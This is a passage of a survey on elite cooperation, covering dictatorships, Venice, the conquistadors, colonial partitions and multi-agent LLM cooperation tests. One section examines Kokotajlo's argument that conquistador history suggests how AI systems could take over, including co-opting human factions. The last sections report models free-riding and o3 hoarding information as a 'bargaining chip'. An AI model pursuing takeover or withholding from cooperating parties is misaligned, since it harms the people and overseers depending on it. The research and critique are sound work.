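The political scientist Paul Cammack objected in 1990 that Higley and Burton's argument was circular. They said that united elites produce stable regimes, but they seemed to decide which elites were united by looking at which regimes were stable. If a coup is taken as proof that an elite was divided, and the absence of coups as proof that it was united, no regime's history could disprove the theory.

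Higley, Burton and Lowell Field replied that elite unity is distinct from stability. Researchers can look for it in how leaders deal with one another, including the compromises they negotiate and the restraint they show towards rivals. In a settlement, leaders change their behaviour before the long period of stability that this change is meant to explain.

The reply answers the logical objection, but the evidence is uneven. In the 1970s Higley and others interviewed several hundred leaders in both the United States and Australia, and found networks of contact linking leaders from different parties and sectors. Interviews are impossible for most of the historical cases, such as the English elite of 1688, so scholars who already know the outcome must judge how far rivals trusted each other.

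Venezuela is a useful test of the theory because it was classified as a successful settlement in 1987, before it failed. Twelve years later its constitution was gone. The case shows that the theory can be wrong about how long unity lasts. Replying that the elite must have become disunited before 1998 would be the kind of reasoning Cammack complained about.

### How a dictator takes power bit by bit

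Higley and Burton described mistrust among elites but did not model the bargaining behind it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik modelled this bargaining in dictatorships.

A dictator rarely has enough power to govern alone, so he shares it with allies such as generals, party bosses and regional leaders. He can then try to take more than his share, for instance by promoting loyal officers or putting the secret police under a relative. His allies can punish him only by attempting a coup, which may get them killed. They also can't see everything he does, so when he replaces a commander, they may not know whether he is preparing a purge or the commander was incompetent.

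An invented example shows how a ruler can exploit this. Suppose his allies see signs of a power grab 40 per cent of the time when he makes one and 10 per cent of the time when he doesn't. They attempt a coup whenever they see signs, and half of all coups succeed. Staying in office is worth 100 to the ruler if he keeps the bargain and 120 if he grabs power, while losing office is worth nothing. If he keeps the bargain, false alarms give him a 5 per cent chance of losing office, so his expected payoff is 95. Grabbing power raises that chance to 20 per cent, but the expected payoff is 96, so he tries it.

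If the ruler survives the first grab, he is stronger, and a coup has only a 40 per cent chance of success. A second grab would make office worth 140, or about 118 to him after allowing for the risk, compared with about 115 if he stops. After the second grab, a coup would succeed only 30 per cent of the time. Suppose an ally gets 30 from a successful coup, nothing from a failed one and 10 from staying loyal. Joining a coup was worth 15 at the start and 12 after the first grab, but it is worth only 9 after the second, so nobody will join. The ruler had about a two-thirds chance of getting this far, and his allies can no longer stop him from taking the rest.

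If the allies could see every power grab, as members can see one another's strength in the coalition model described earlier, the dictator would never make the first one. It would be worth only 60 to him, while keeping the bargain would be worth 100.

Svolik called a regime a contested autocracy if the ruler's allies can still threaten him, and an established autocracy if they can't. As a regime moves from contested to established, the allies can fail in two ways. They may overthrow a ruler who kept his word, or wait until it is too late to act against one who didn't.

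### Who removes dictators

Svolik also collected data on how dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008. About two thirds left office by non-constitutional means, rather than by dying in office, retiring under the rules or losing an election. The table covers the 303 of these dictators whose manner of removal he could establish.

| How the dictator fell | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
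| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than six times as many dictators as popular uprisings did. The figures may slightly exaggerate the role of insiders, because soldiers sometimes act when crowds are already protesting. For example, the Egyptian army pushed out President Mubarak during mass protests in 2011, after the period Svolik covered. His removal would fit more than one row.

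The data also fit the model's prediction that the risk of a coup falls the longer a dictator has ruled. But this pattern could appear even if no ruler ever gained power at his allies' expense. If some rulers are weak from the start and others strong, the weak ones fall early, and most of those still in office after ten years are strong.

### What councils and parties do

If hidden information makes coups more likely, rulers and their allies would both benefit from a way to share it. Boix and Svolik argue in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* that sharing information is a main function of ruling councils, parties and legislatures in dictatorships.

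In one model of dictatorship, the ruler promises his allies a share of the regime's income, but only he knows how large the income is. In a crisis there is nothing to share. If the allies always believe him when he reports a crisis, he can report one every year and keep everything. They must therefore consider rebelling whenever he fails to pay, and they will sometimes overthrow a ruler who told the truth. Cartel members similarly start price wars when demand is weak, even though no one has cheated.

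A council that reviews the accounts lets the allies tell whether the ruler is facing a crisis or lying about one. Honest rulers no longer face rebellions in bad years, and they have more reason to stay honest because they can expect to rule longer. The table shows the lowest discount factor at which the ruler keeps his promise, for a regime that has a crisis one year in five and owes the allies half of its income in a good year.

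| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Discount factor needed without a council | With a council | Honest ruler's yearly risk of overthrow without a council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 10% |
| 25% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 2% |

The council helps in every row, but it can't replace the threat of rebellion. A ruler with strong allies and no council needs less patience to keep his word than one with weak allies and a council.

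The more power a ruler holds himself, the weaker his allies are, because a larger share of them must defect to bring him down. Suppose a government needs the support of people with 60 per cent of the power in the country. A ruler with 10 per cent needs allies with another 50 per cent, which leaves 40 per cent outside the government. A challenger backed by all the outsiders needs another 20 per cent, so two fifths of the allies must defect. If the ruler's own power rises to 30 per cent, he needs allies with only 30 per cent, and two thirds of them must defect.

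The history of the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making committee, fits this account. From 1919 until the purges of 1936–38, the Politburo generally followed its rules on membership and decisions. By the end of the purges, Stalin was too strong for his colleagues to remove. The rules hardly changed, but he made the important decisions with four to eight people of his choosing, often late at night and without keeping a record. When his health declined and he spent more time away from Moscow, the others began to meet without him under regular procedures, including 39 times in 1950.

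After Stalin died in 1953, the Politburo became a working institution again. In 1957 a majority of its members tried to remove Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, but he appealed to the party's larger Central Committee and won. He demoted his opponents rather than having them shot. In 1964 his colleagues removed him, and he retired on a pension. Because the losers of both contests survived, Soviet leaders had less to fear from the next one.

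Mexico changed more sharply. It had more than 50 presidents in the first four decades after independence in 1821, or about one every nine months. After an assassin killed president-elect Álvaro Obregón in 1928, President Plutarco Elías Calles persuaded generals and party leaders to join a single party. About a quarter of the army rebelled in 1929 and lost. From 1934 each president served six years and then left, and the party, later called the PRI, held the presidency until 2000. When Calles tried to keep control from behind the scenes, President Lázaro Cárdenas exiled him in 1936.

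Boix and Svolik also compared dictatorships around the world since 1950. Dictators with a legislature lasted 8.47 years on average, compared with 6.06 years for those without one. After allowing for differences such as income and economic growth, they estimated that having a legislature cut the yearly risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would otherwise have been.

That estimate probably overstates the effect of legislatures. Dictators who took power in a coup or civil war tended to abolish them, so politics was often already violent in countries without one. Rulers who feel secure may also be more willing to allow a legislature. The case histories are better evidence that institutions matter, because they follow the same country before and after a change, but there are only two.

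Some evidence supports the claim that institutions depend on the balance of power. A ruler whose country depends on a single export can seize the income and buy obedience, so he needs fewer allies. In a diversified economy, a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one in a given year, compared with 1 in 28 in an economy with a single export. But oil exports alone made no clear difference, which is a problem for the theory because oil is the obvious example of income that a ruler can control.

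### Why sharing power can backfire

By Meng and colleagues' definition, a ruler shares power only if breaking the deal would harm him, so having a party or legislature isn't enough to show that he does. Saudi citizens receive well-paid public jobs, but this gives them no way to punish the government if it takes the jobs away. Many ruling parties are also weak, since the leader who created them can dismiss their officials, and many don't outlive him. Parties that existed before taking power are more likely to constrain a leader.

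If institutions are too weak to punish the ruler, his allies need weapons or troops of their own. The ruler might appoint an independent defence minister, or let former rebels keep their guns. This makes his promises more believable, but allies who can defend their own share can often take his too. The Kurdish forces in northern Iraq made it costly for Baghdad to break its promises of self-rule. They also helped the region become almost independent when wars weakened the central government in 1991 and 2003.

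Researchers disagree about whether sharing power with rival groups usually does more to invite coups or to discourage rebellion. Philip Roessler, who studied African governments, argued that it invites coups because the groups still can't trust the ruler's promises. Anne Meng argued that government positions can secure those groups a share of future benefits, which gives them less reason to rebel.

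If Roessler is right, a ruler may knowingly accept a higher risk of civil war to reduce his own risk of being overthrown. Suppose that excluding a rival group leads to a rebellion in 10 per cent of years, and that one rebellion in ten overthrows him. His yearly risk of being overthrown is then 1 per cent. If he brings the group into government, it attempts a coup in only 4 per cent of years, but half of the attempts succeed, so his risk is 2 per cent. Excluding the group is therefore safer for him, even though it leads to violence more than twice as often and other people suffer most of that violence.

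A ruler may also refuse to share power even when sharing would keep him in office for life. In a model by Jack Paine, who co-wrote the review, dictators care about their total income as well as their survival. Suppose a ruler can keep 40 a year for ever by sharing power, or 90 a year by refusing, until a revolution removes him after ten years. With a discount factor of 0.9, sharing is worth 400 to him today and refusing about 586, so he knowingly chooses the shorter reign.

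### Leaders fall more often than regimes

Removing a dictator doesn't necessarily end the dictatorship. In 2014 Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz published data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They treated a regime as continuing when the same group kept control under the same basic rules for choosing leaders, even if the leader changed. They count the Soviet Union after Khrushchev as the same regime, but not Iran after the Shah.

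In their data, regimes run by a dominant party lasted about 26 years on average, those built around one person about 11, and military regimes about 7. All three averages are longer than the typical cartel's lifespan. The average dictator stays in power for six to eight years, so dominant-party regimes must usually survive several changes of leader. For example, if leaders last seven years on average and a regime survives two out of every three changes, it will last about 21 years on average.

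The fall of a regime may not free the people it ruled. About half of the regime changes in the data replaced one autocracy with another. Old elites can also keep much of their influence under democracy. Chile's dictatorship ended in 1990, but its constitution remained in force, and General Pinochet commanded the army until 1998.

Svolik's figures therefore support only the narrower claim that dictators have good reason to fear their colleagues. This fear causes purges, coups and bad appointments. But a coup usually needs several powerful people to cooperate in secret, so a successful one is also an example of joint action. And when a quarrel replaces one general with another, little changes for most of the population.

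### Venice

The Republic of Venice shows how long a ruling class can hold together. In its early centuries, its leaders, the doges, often tried to found dynasties, and rivals killed, blinded or drove out many of them. After a mob murdered a doge in 1172, the leading families took control of choosing a successor and gradually reduced the office's powers.

From 1268 they chose each doge through alternating rounds of lottery and voting:

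1. Members of the Great Council, the republic's main assembly, drew lots to select 30 of their number, and then drew again to leave 9.
2. The 9 named 40 people, whom a lottery cut to 12.
3. The 12 named 25, whom a lottery cut to 9.
4. The 9 named 45, whom a lottery cut to 11.
5. The 11 named the 41 electors, and a candidate needed the votes of at least 25 of them to become doge.

The lotteries made it hard to know whom to bribe, and the votes kept out candidates with many enemies. The new doge swore to obey a long list of restrictions, and councillors monitored whether he kept his oath.

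In 1297 Venice's Great Council began to restrict membership to an established group of families, but it first let in many new ones and roughly doubled in size. This gave most of the people who could have organised a rebellion a share in the government. After a failed revolt in 1310, the nobles created the Council of Ten to guard against plots. Its members served for one year and couldn't immediately serve again, so they had little chance to seize power themselves.

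In 1355 Doge Marino Faliero of Venice plotted to make himself a prince. The Council of Ten learned of the plot and had him beheaded within days. A century later the Ten forced another doge, Francesco Foscari, to step down after 34 years in office. Other members of the elite had removed both men, and the republic went on as before. It lasted until Napoleon's army threatened the city in 1797, five centuries after the nobles began to restrict entry to their ranks.

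The nobles also acted together abroad, running an overseas empire and fighting long wars against Genoa and the Ottomans. When a Genoese fleet nearly captured the city in 1379–80, Venice raised money from its wealthy citizens and afterwards rewarded 30 more families with admission to the nobility. Most Venetians and the peoples of the empire had no vote in these decisions.

Venice was exceptional. Genoa was also a rich trading republic run by a few families, but those families fought repeated civil wars and several times handed the city to a foreign ruler. Venice's record shows that a ruling class can stay united for centuries. But Venice is famous partly because it lasted, so its record can't show how often other ruling classes would succeed with the same rules.

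## Rival conquerors and colonial powers

Venice's nobles ruled an overseas empire while keeping the peace among themselves. The Spaniards who invaded Mexico and Peru fought one another during both conquests and still won.

### Cortés and Narváez in Mexico

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. Diego Velázquez, the governor of Cuba, had sent him to explore and trade, but Cortés soon renounced the governor's authority and set out to conquer the Aztec empire.

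His expedition almost ended that September in Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. Hassig's *Xicotencatl* reports that the Tlaxcalans killed more than 45 Spaniards and left Cortés with about 250, some unfit to fight. A split among the Tlaxcalans saved him. Their general, Xicotencatl, wanted to continue the war, while his main political rival, King Maxixcatl, wanted an alliance. When the ruling council ordered a halt, Xicotencatl refused. Maxixcatl's commander and an allied city then withdrew their troops, which left Xicotencatl with too few men to continue.

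The alliance made sense for Tlaxcala. The Aztecs had almost surrounded it, and Spanish horses and guns could break up enemy formations so that Tlaxcala's much larger army could attack them. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in Oxford University Press's *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the Tlaxcalans misjudged what would follow. The empires they knew taxed their subjects but let them run their own affairs, whereas Spain meant to rule directly.

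Cortés reached Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in November 1519 and took its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. Velázquez then sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés. *La expedición de Pánfilo de Narváez y la Batalla de Cempoala* (Brokmann, 2020) gives Narváez 600 to 800 Spanish soldiers, while *The Narvaez Expedition* (Fitch, 2004) puts the force at over a thousand. Cortés sent Narváez gifts and a message that there was enough gold for everyone, but Narváez had the larger army and apparently hoped to take Mexico for himself. Moctezuma tried to play the two sides against each other.

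On 27 May 1520 Cortés attacked at night in heavy rain with about 260 men. In his own letter to the king, which Fitch (2004) reproduces in *Cortes Defeats Narvaez*, he reported losing only two men. He captured Narváez and promised the defeated soldiers gold, and most of them joined him.

The Spaniards therefore lost almost none of their combined strength in the battle itself, but Cortés's absence from the capital did far more damage. The men he had left behind massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. By the time Cortés had fought his way out and reached Tlaxcala again, more than 865 Spaniards and 1,000 Tlaxcalans had died, by Hassig's count. He had lost more Spaniards than he had first brought to Mexico. Narváez's fleet had also brought smallpox, which killed Moctezuma's successor and Maxixcatl.

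Tlaxcala could probably have destroyed the survivors, but its rulers instead renewed the alliance on better terms, including a promise of lordship over three nearby cities. Navarrete (2021), in *¿Qué tipo de guerra fue la llamada conquista?*, estimates that more than 100,000 fighters took part in the final campaign against Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 of them Spanish. The Spaniards relied on their hosts and allies for food during 25 of the war's 28 months. The city surrendered on 13 August 1521.

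The conquest required cooperation on a huge scale, mostly between the Spaniards and peoples who wanted to end Aztec rule. Those allies did not get the terms they had bargained for. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the sixteenth century, but under Spanish rule.

### Pizarro and Almagro in Peru

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just as Atahualpa was defeating his brother Huáscar in a war for the throne. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a meeting, ambushed his retinue and seized him. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom, killed Atahualpa anyway in 1533, and ruled through another member of the royal family, Manco Inca.

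The Spaniards in Peru also exploited old enmities. Osprey Publishing's *The Inca Civil War* describes how Cañari chiefs sided with Huáscar against Atahualpa. Bravo Guerreira (2003), in *Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España*, collects early testimony that the Cañari and the Chachapoya then supported Pizarro's army. When Manco rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cuzco, the Inca capital, the defenders included 196 Spaniards and some 500 allies from these two peoples, according to HistoryNet. The Spaniards thus had far fewer local allies there than at Tenochtitlan, although Manco's army was enormous.

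Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, returned from an expedition to Chile in 1537 and claimed Cuzco. He took the city and imprisoned Pizarro's brothers, according to Prescott's *History Of The Conquest Of Peru*. Almagro tried to win over Manco, who did not trust him, and then crowned Manco's half-brother Paullu as a rival Inca. The two Spanish factions agreed to a truce, but Pizarro broke it once his brother Hernando was free. Hernando's army beat Almagro's at Las Salinas in April 1538, and Hernando had Almagro executed that July.

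Almagro's followers murdered Francisco Pizarro in 1541, and a royal governor defeated them the next year. Pizarro's brother Gonzalo then led a revolt that killed the king's viceroy in 1546 and lasted until 1548. Although the conquerors had almost entirely failed to keep peace among themselves, and both of the original partners had died violently, Spain kept Peru for almost three centuries.

The Spaniards' quarrels may have given the Incas some time. Manco set up a small independent state in the mountains of Vilcabamba, which the Spaniards didn't conquer until 1572. But he found it hard to exploit his enemies' divisions. He gave refuge to some of the men who had killed Pizarro, and they murdered him too, apparently in the hope of a pardon.

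A divided society offers an invader more potential allies, but a centralised one is easier to take over by capturing its ruler. Pizarro gained control over much of the Inca state by seizing the emperor Atahualpa. The Maya had no single ruler, and their last independent kingdom held out until 1697.

### Partitioning Poland

Conquerors can also agree on shares in advance. In 1772 Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed on the first of three partitions of Poland, whose noblemen had often paralysed its parliament with a veto that any single member could cast.

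| Partition | Powers that took land | Share of Poland's original territory left | What happened between the partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | Austria, Prussia, Russia | About 70% | Austria and Prussia were at war by 1778 |
| 1793 | Prussia, Russia | About 30% | Austria resented its exclusion |
| 1795 | Austria, Prussia, Russia | None | The three came close to war over Poland and Saxony in 1814–15 |

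The first agreement to partition Poland set out which provinces each power would annex. The powers occupied the land and then made the Polish parliament ratify the loss in 1773. No outside party enforced the deal, but each power held its share with its own troops, and because their gains were roughly balanced, none had much new reason to fear the others.

The agreement covered little beyond Poland. In 1778, after Austria tried to acquire part of Bavaria, Prussia invaded Bohemia. The two sides fought no major battle, though thousands of soldiers died of disease and hunger, and Russia helped mediate a peace.

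Poland tried to exploit the rivalry among its neighbours. It signed an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a stronger constitution the next year. In 1792 a group of Polish magnates who opposed the constitution asked Russia to intervene. Prussia refused to help its ally and then joined Russia in the second partition. After a Polish uprising in 1794, Austria and Russia settled the main terms of the third partition, and Prussia accepted them in October 1795.

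The partitions outlasted many breakdowns in relations between the partners. Prussia and Austria contributed troops to Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, and fought each other in 1866. Between those wars, in 1863, Prussia offered to help Russia suppress another Polish revolt, because a free Poland would have threatened them both. Rivalry did eventually free Poland, but only in 1918, 123 years after the final partition. By then the First World War had set Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary, and all three empires had collapsed.

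### Rules for taking Africa

The Berlin Conference brought together 14 governments from November 1884 to February 1885, and no African ruler took part. In its General Act, the governments promised free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers. They also agreed that any power claiming a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others and maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights. The powers drew most of the continent's colonial borders later, in treaties between two countries at a time, although the conference is commonly believed to have divided up Africa.

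They kept these rules unevenly. King Leopold II of Belgium, whose personal Congo state won recognition around the time of the conference, soon broke the promise of free trade by claiming monopolies over rubber and ivory. His agents forced people to collect the rubber, and the violence, hunger and disease that followed may have killed millions. The other signatories did little about it for years.

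The colonial powers were more successful at avoiding war with one another. In 1898 a small French expedition and a much larger British-led army met at Fashoda on the upper Nile. France backed down, and the two governments agreed on a boundary in 1899. Italy fought the Ottoman Empire, another signatory, in 1911–12 and took Libya. But the western European powers did not fight one another over Africa before 1914, by which time they controlled about nine tenths of it.

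The colonial powers' peace in Africa ended when they went to war in Europe. The Berlin Conference's General Act included a way to keep the Congo basin neutral, and Belgium proposed using it in August 1914, but fighting soon spread there. Roughly 100,000 African carriers died serving the British side alone. The victors then took over Germany's colonies, so the collapse of cooperation mostly meant a change of ruler for the people living there.

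### When the weak gained from rivalry

Britain's American colonies gained much more from a quarrel between great powers. France had lost the Seven Years' War to Britain in 1763 and wanted to weaken its rival. It secretly supplied the American rebels with gunpowder and weapons from 1776 and openly allied with them in 1778. At Yorktown in 1781, French soldiers made up almost half of the besieging army, and a French fleet kept the British from rescuing their troops. Britain recognised American independence in 1783.

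Britain had little to offer France in return for staying out, whereas Poland's neighbours all wanted land and there was enough for each to have some. France wanted Britain to lose its colonies, and gave up any claim to British territory on the North American mainland in the treaty of 1778. Rivals are less likely to make a deal at a weaker party's expense when one of them mainly wants the other to lose.

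Native nations were also weaker than Britain, but they did not gain. In the peace treaty, Britain ceded land as far west as the Mississippi to the United States without consulting the Native nations who lived there.

The Haitian Revolution is a sharper test because the rivalry stopped and restarted during it. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in August 1791. By 1793 France was at war with Spain and Britain, and both invaded the colony. Toussaint Louverture, who became the rebels' leading general, first fought for Spain. French officials in the colony began freeing slaves in 1793, partly to win soldiers, and France abolished slavery in all its colonies in February 1794. Louverture joined the French side a few months later. Spain made peace in 1795, and the British left in 1798 after losing well over 10,000 men, mostly to disease.

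In October 1801 Britain and France agreed on preliminary peace terms, which opened the Atlantic to French troopships. Napoleon sent an army that landed in early 1802, captured Louverture and deported him to France, where he died. War between Britain and France resumed in May 1803, and the British navy blockaded the French troops in the colony's ports. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had taken over the rebel army, defeated them in November and declared independence on 1 January 1804.

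The timing suggests the rivalry mattered, but the rebels' army and yellow fever did most of the damage to the French. The Americans also had an army in the field before France joined them openly. In both cases, rivalry between great powers helped rebels who could already fight. The rivalry did not protect Haiti for long. In 1825, with Europe at peace, France sent warships to demand 150 million francs in return for recognition, and Haiti agreed to pay.

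### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used the Spanish conquests to argue that a small AI system might take over the world without overwhelming technology. Afonso de Albuquerque, his third case, seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. All three men faced enemies on their own side. Kokotajlo concluded that AI systems could displace humans even while competing fiercely with each other, so any difficulty they had coordinating would do little to protect people. He also expected them to coordinate well.

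In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight. This fits Mexico well, and it means the conquerors' disunity matters less than whether they can recruit among the people they hope to rule. Kokotajlo suggested that AI advisers might help one human faction defeat another and then end up in charge of both.

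Disease is the most common objection, since smallpox weakened the Aztecs and probably helped to set off the Inca civil war. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo recorded his expectations and then checked them against Prescott's history. He judged that Cortés would have had more than a one in ten chance of success without the epidemic, which also killed Cortés's allies. That is enough to support the claim that such a conquest was possible, though it is one reader's estimate from a nineteenth-century book. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that Europeans gained much less in other places, including Japan, China and the Maya lands.

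The critic's list matters because Kokotajlo chose his cases because the conquerors succeeded. Accused of cherry-picking, he replied that all three conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that he had predicted a third example before he found Afonso, though he was looking for another success. Asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve Spanish parties had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Narváez led one of the failed expeditions, sailing for Florida in 1527 with 600 men, of whom Brokmann reports that four survived.

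Leaving out failed expeditions can hide how much unity matters. Suppose 100 divided expeditions set out and 5 succeed, while 20 united ones set out and 10 succeed. The united expeditions succeed ten times as often, but a historian who studies only the 15 successes will find that a third of the conquerors were divided, and might conclude that unity hardly matters. The histories of Mexico and Peru prove that a divided group can conquer a larger one, and they show how, but nobody can work out the odds from them. The same is true of the Haitian and American revolutions, which are famous because they succeeded.

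The comparison with AI systems is also imperfect in several ways, some of them reassuring. Rival Spaniards shared a religion, a language and a king who could pardon or reward them. Narváez's men wanted gold, and Cortés could offer it to them, so they lost little by changing sides. An AI system might get nothing it values from a rival's victory, which would give it a reason to help people instead. Humans also build AI systems, run the computers they need and can test them before giving them any power, whereas the Aztecs had no such control over Cortés. The Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, while people today can read about it.

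Other differences, however, would favor AI systems. Pizarro couldn't replace a dead soldier for months, but an AI system can run as many copies of itself as it has computers for. The Spaniards' technical lead was modest and their enemies learned quickly, whereas the lead of future AI systems over people could keep growing. Businesses and governments already give AI systems access to their networks, so those systems wouldn't have to fight their way in. If AI systems can also make the binding commitments that some theorists expect, they may lose less by fighting each other than the conquistadors did.

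## Tests of AI agents in cooperation games

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's AI agents, can play the same cooperation games as paid volunteers. Researchers can therefore test whether more capable agents cooperate better, as they should if coordination failures come mainly from a lack of skill. Most of these tests measure how well a small group acts together over a few dozen rounds. The group has no outsider to exploit or resist, so the results don't show how much power a badly coordinated group would have.

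### Reasoning and free-riding

In GovSim, a test that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language-model agents shared a renewable resource, and most groups exhausted it. Smaller models did especially badly, which suggested that better models might avoid exhausting it.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found signs of the opposite. They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Agents could also join a group whose members used a separate allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish one another. Counting that allowance, each agent earned 52 tokens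 a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or fewer | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
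| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The two o1 models free-rode heavily. The results for o3-mini are less clear, because it contributed more on average when it reasoned longer. But its earnings fell below the 40 tokens it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. An average contribution of 12.6 would by itself have raised earnings to about 47.5, so each agent must have lost about ten tokens a round to punishment.

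All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, but the developer alone doesn't explain the gap, because OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. Results from a few OpenAI reasoning models still don't establish whether those from other companies would free-ride too.

### Sharing information that costs nothing to share

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested agents in a game where, unlike in a public goods game, they gained nothing by withholding what they held. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information spread among them. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. Agents could request and send as many pieces as they liked for free, and a sender kept its own copy. An agent's earnings depended only on the tasks it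 finished, so sending a piece neither helped nor hurt the sender. The instructions told every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue.

To find the best attainable result, the researchers ran a simple program that asks for every missing piece, sends every piece others ask for and submits each task as soon as it is ready. A task takes two rounds this way, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds, which is close to the program's actual average of 204.

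Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79 per cent of that total and OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 per cent, but the more capable o3 reached only 17 per cent. Across the eight models, the correlation between performance and rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, was just 0.16. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8. The study therefore shows that a capable model can cooperate badly, but not that capability makes no difference in general.

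A low score could mean that agents won't share or that they can't organise the work. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software made all the necessary requests and the models only had to answer them, so a model that still scored badly was failing to share. In the other, software answered every request truthfully and the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score showed a lack of skill at organising the work.

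They also tested three remedies. The first spelled out the steps of asking, sending and submitting. The second paid a sender $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a task was worth. The third stopped each agent from seeing the others' earnings, public messages and its own earlier notes. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best attainable total.

| Model | Normal | Requests automated | Replies automated | Steps spelled out | Bonus for sending | Less information shown |
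|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 | 32 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

o3 reached 95 per cent when replies were automated, so it could do the work, but only 15 per cent when requests were automated, because it didn't send what the others needed. In 39 per cent of its private notes it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at asking for what it needed and at submitting its tasks.

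The diagnosis is less certain for o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, which did much worse when software made their requests for them. Relieving the agents of this task shouldn't in itself have lowered their scores. When the agents made their own requests, o3-mini truthfully answered 95 per cent of those it received. The automatic requests may have changed how the models behaved, for instance by arriving in much larger numbers.

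The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which is consistent with o3 withholding information when sharing earned it nothing. GPT-5 mini improved more when the researchers spelled out the steps. It may have been trying to cooperate but failed to infer that this meant sending information immediately. Showing less information helped several of the weaker models but made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, perhaps because it had used the others' progress to coordinate. No remedy brought any model above 82 per cent.

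### Draining a shared energy reserve

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on GovSim's shared-resource problem. Four copies of a model each ran a household that generated electricity by day and used 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. After using its own stored power, each household was 2.75 kWh short, or 11 kWh for the group. Each household could switch off some appliances, draw on a shared reserve or fall back on the grid.

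The reserve held up to 60 kWh and refilled fastest when it was half full. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own electricity running and a warning that heavy use could reduce what the reserve provided later. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the game would last 24 rounds.

The researchers calculated the best attainable outcome as the result a single planner would get for all four households. The planner chose one rule for everyone to minimise the group's lost service, with a discount factor of 0.95, and counted a kilowatt-hour from the grid as twice as bad as one switched off. In every version of the game, this planner kept the reserve at least half full. The table shows how far below half full the real groups fell on average.

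| Most the reserve could refill per round | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |
| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models managed the reserve well until it could no longer refill fast enough to meet their demand. In the harshest version, 29 of the 30 groups nearly emptied it. While the reserve was in good condition, the households could have kept it half full by each using about half a kilowatt-hour less per night.

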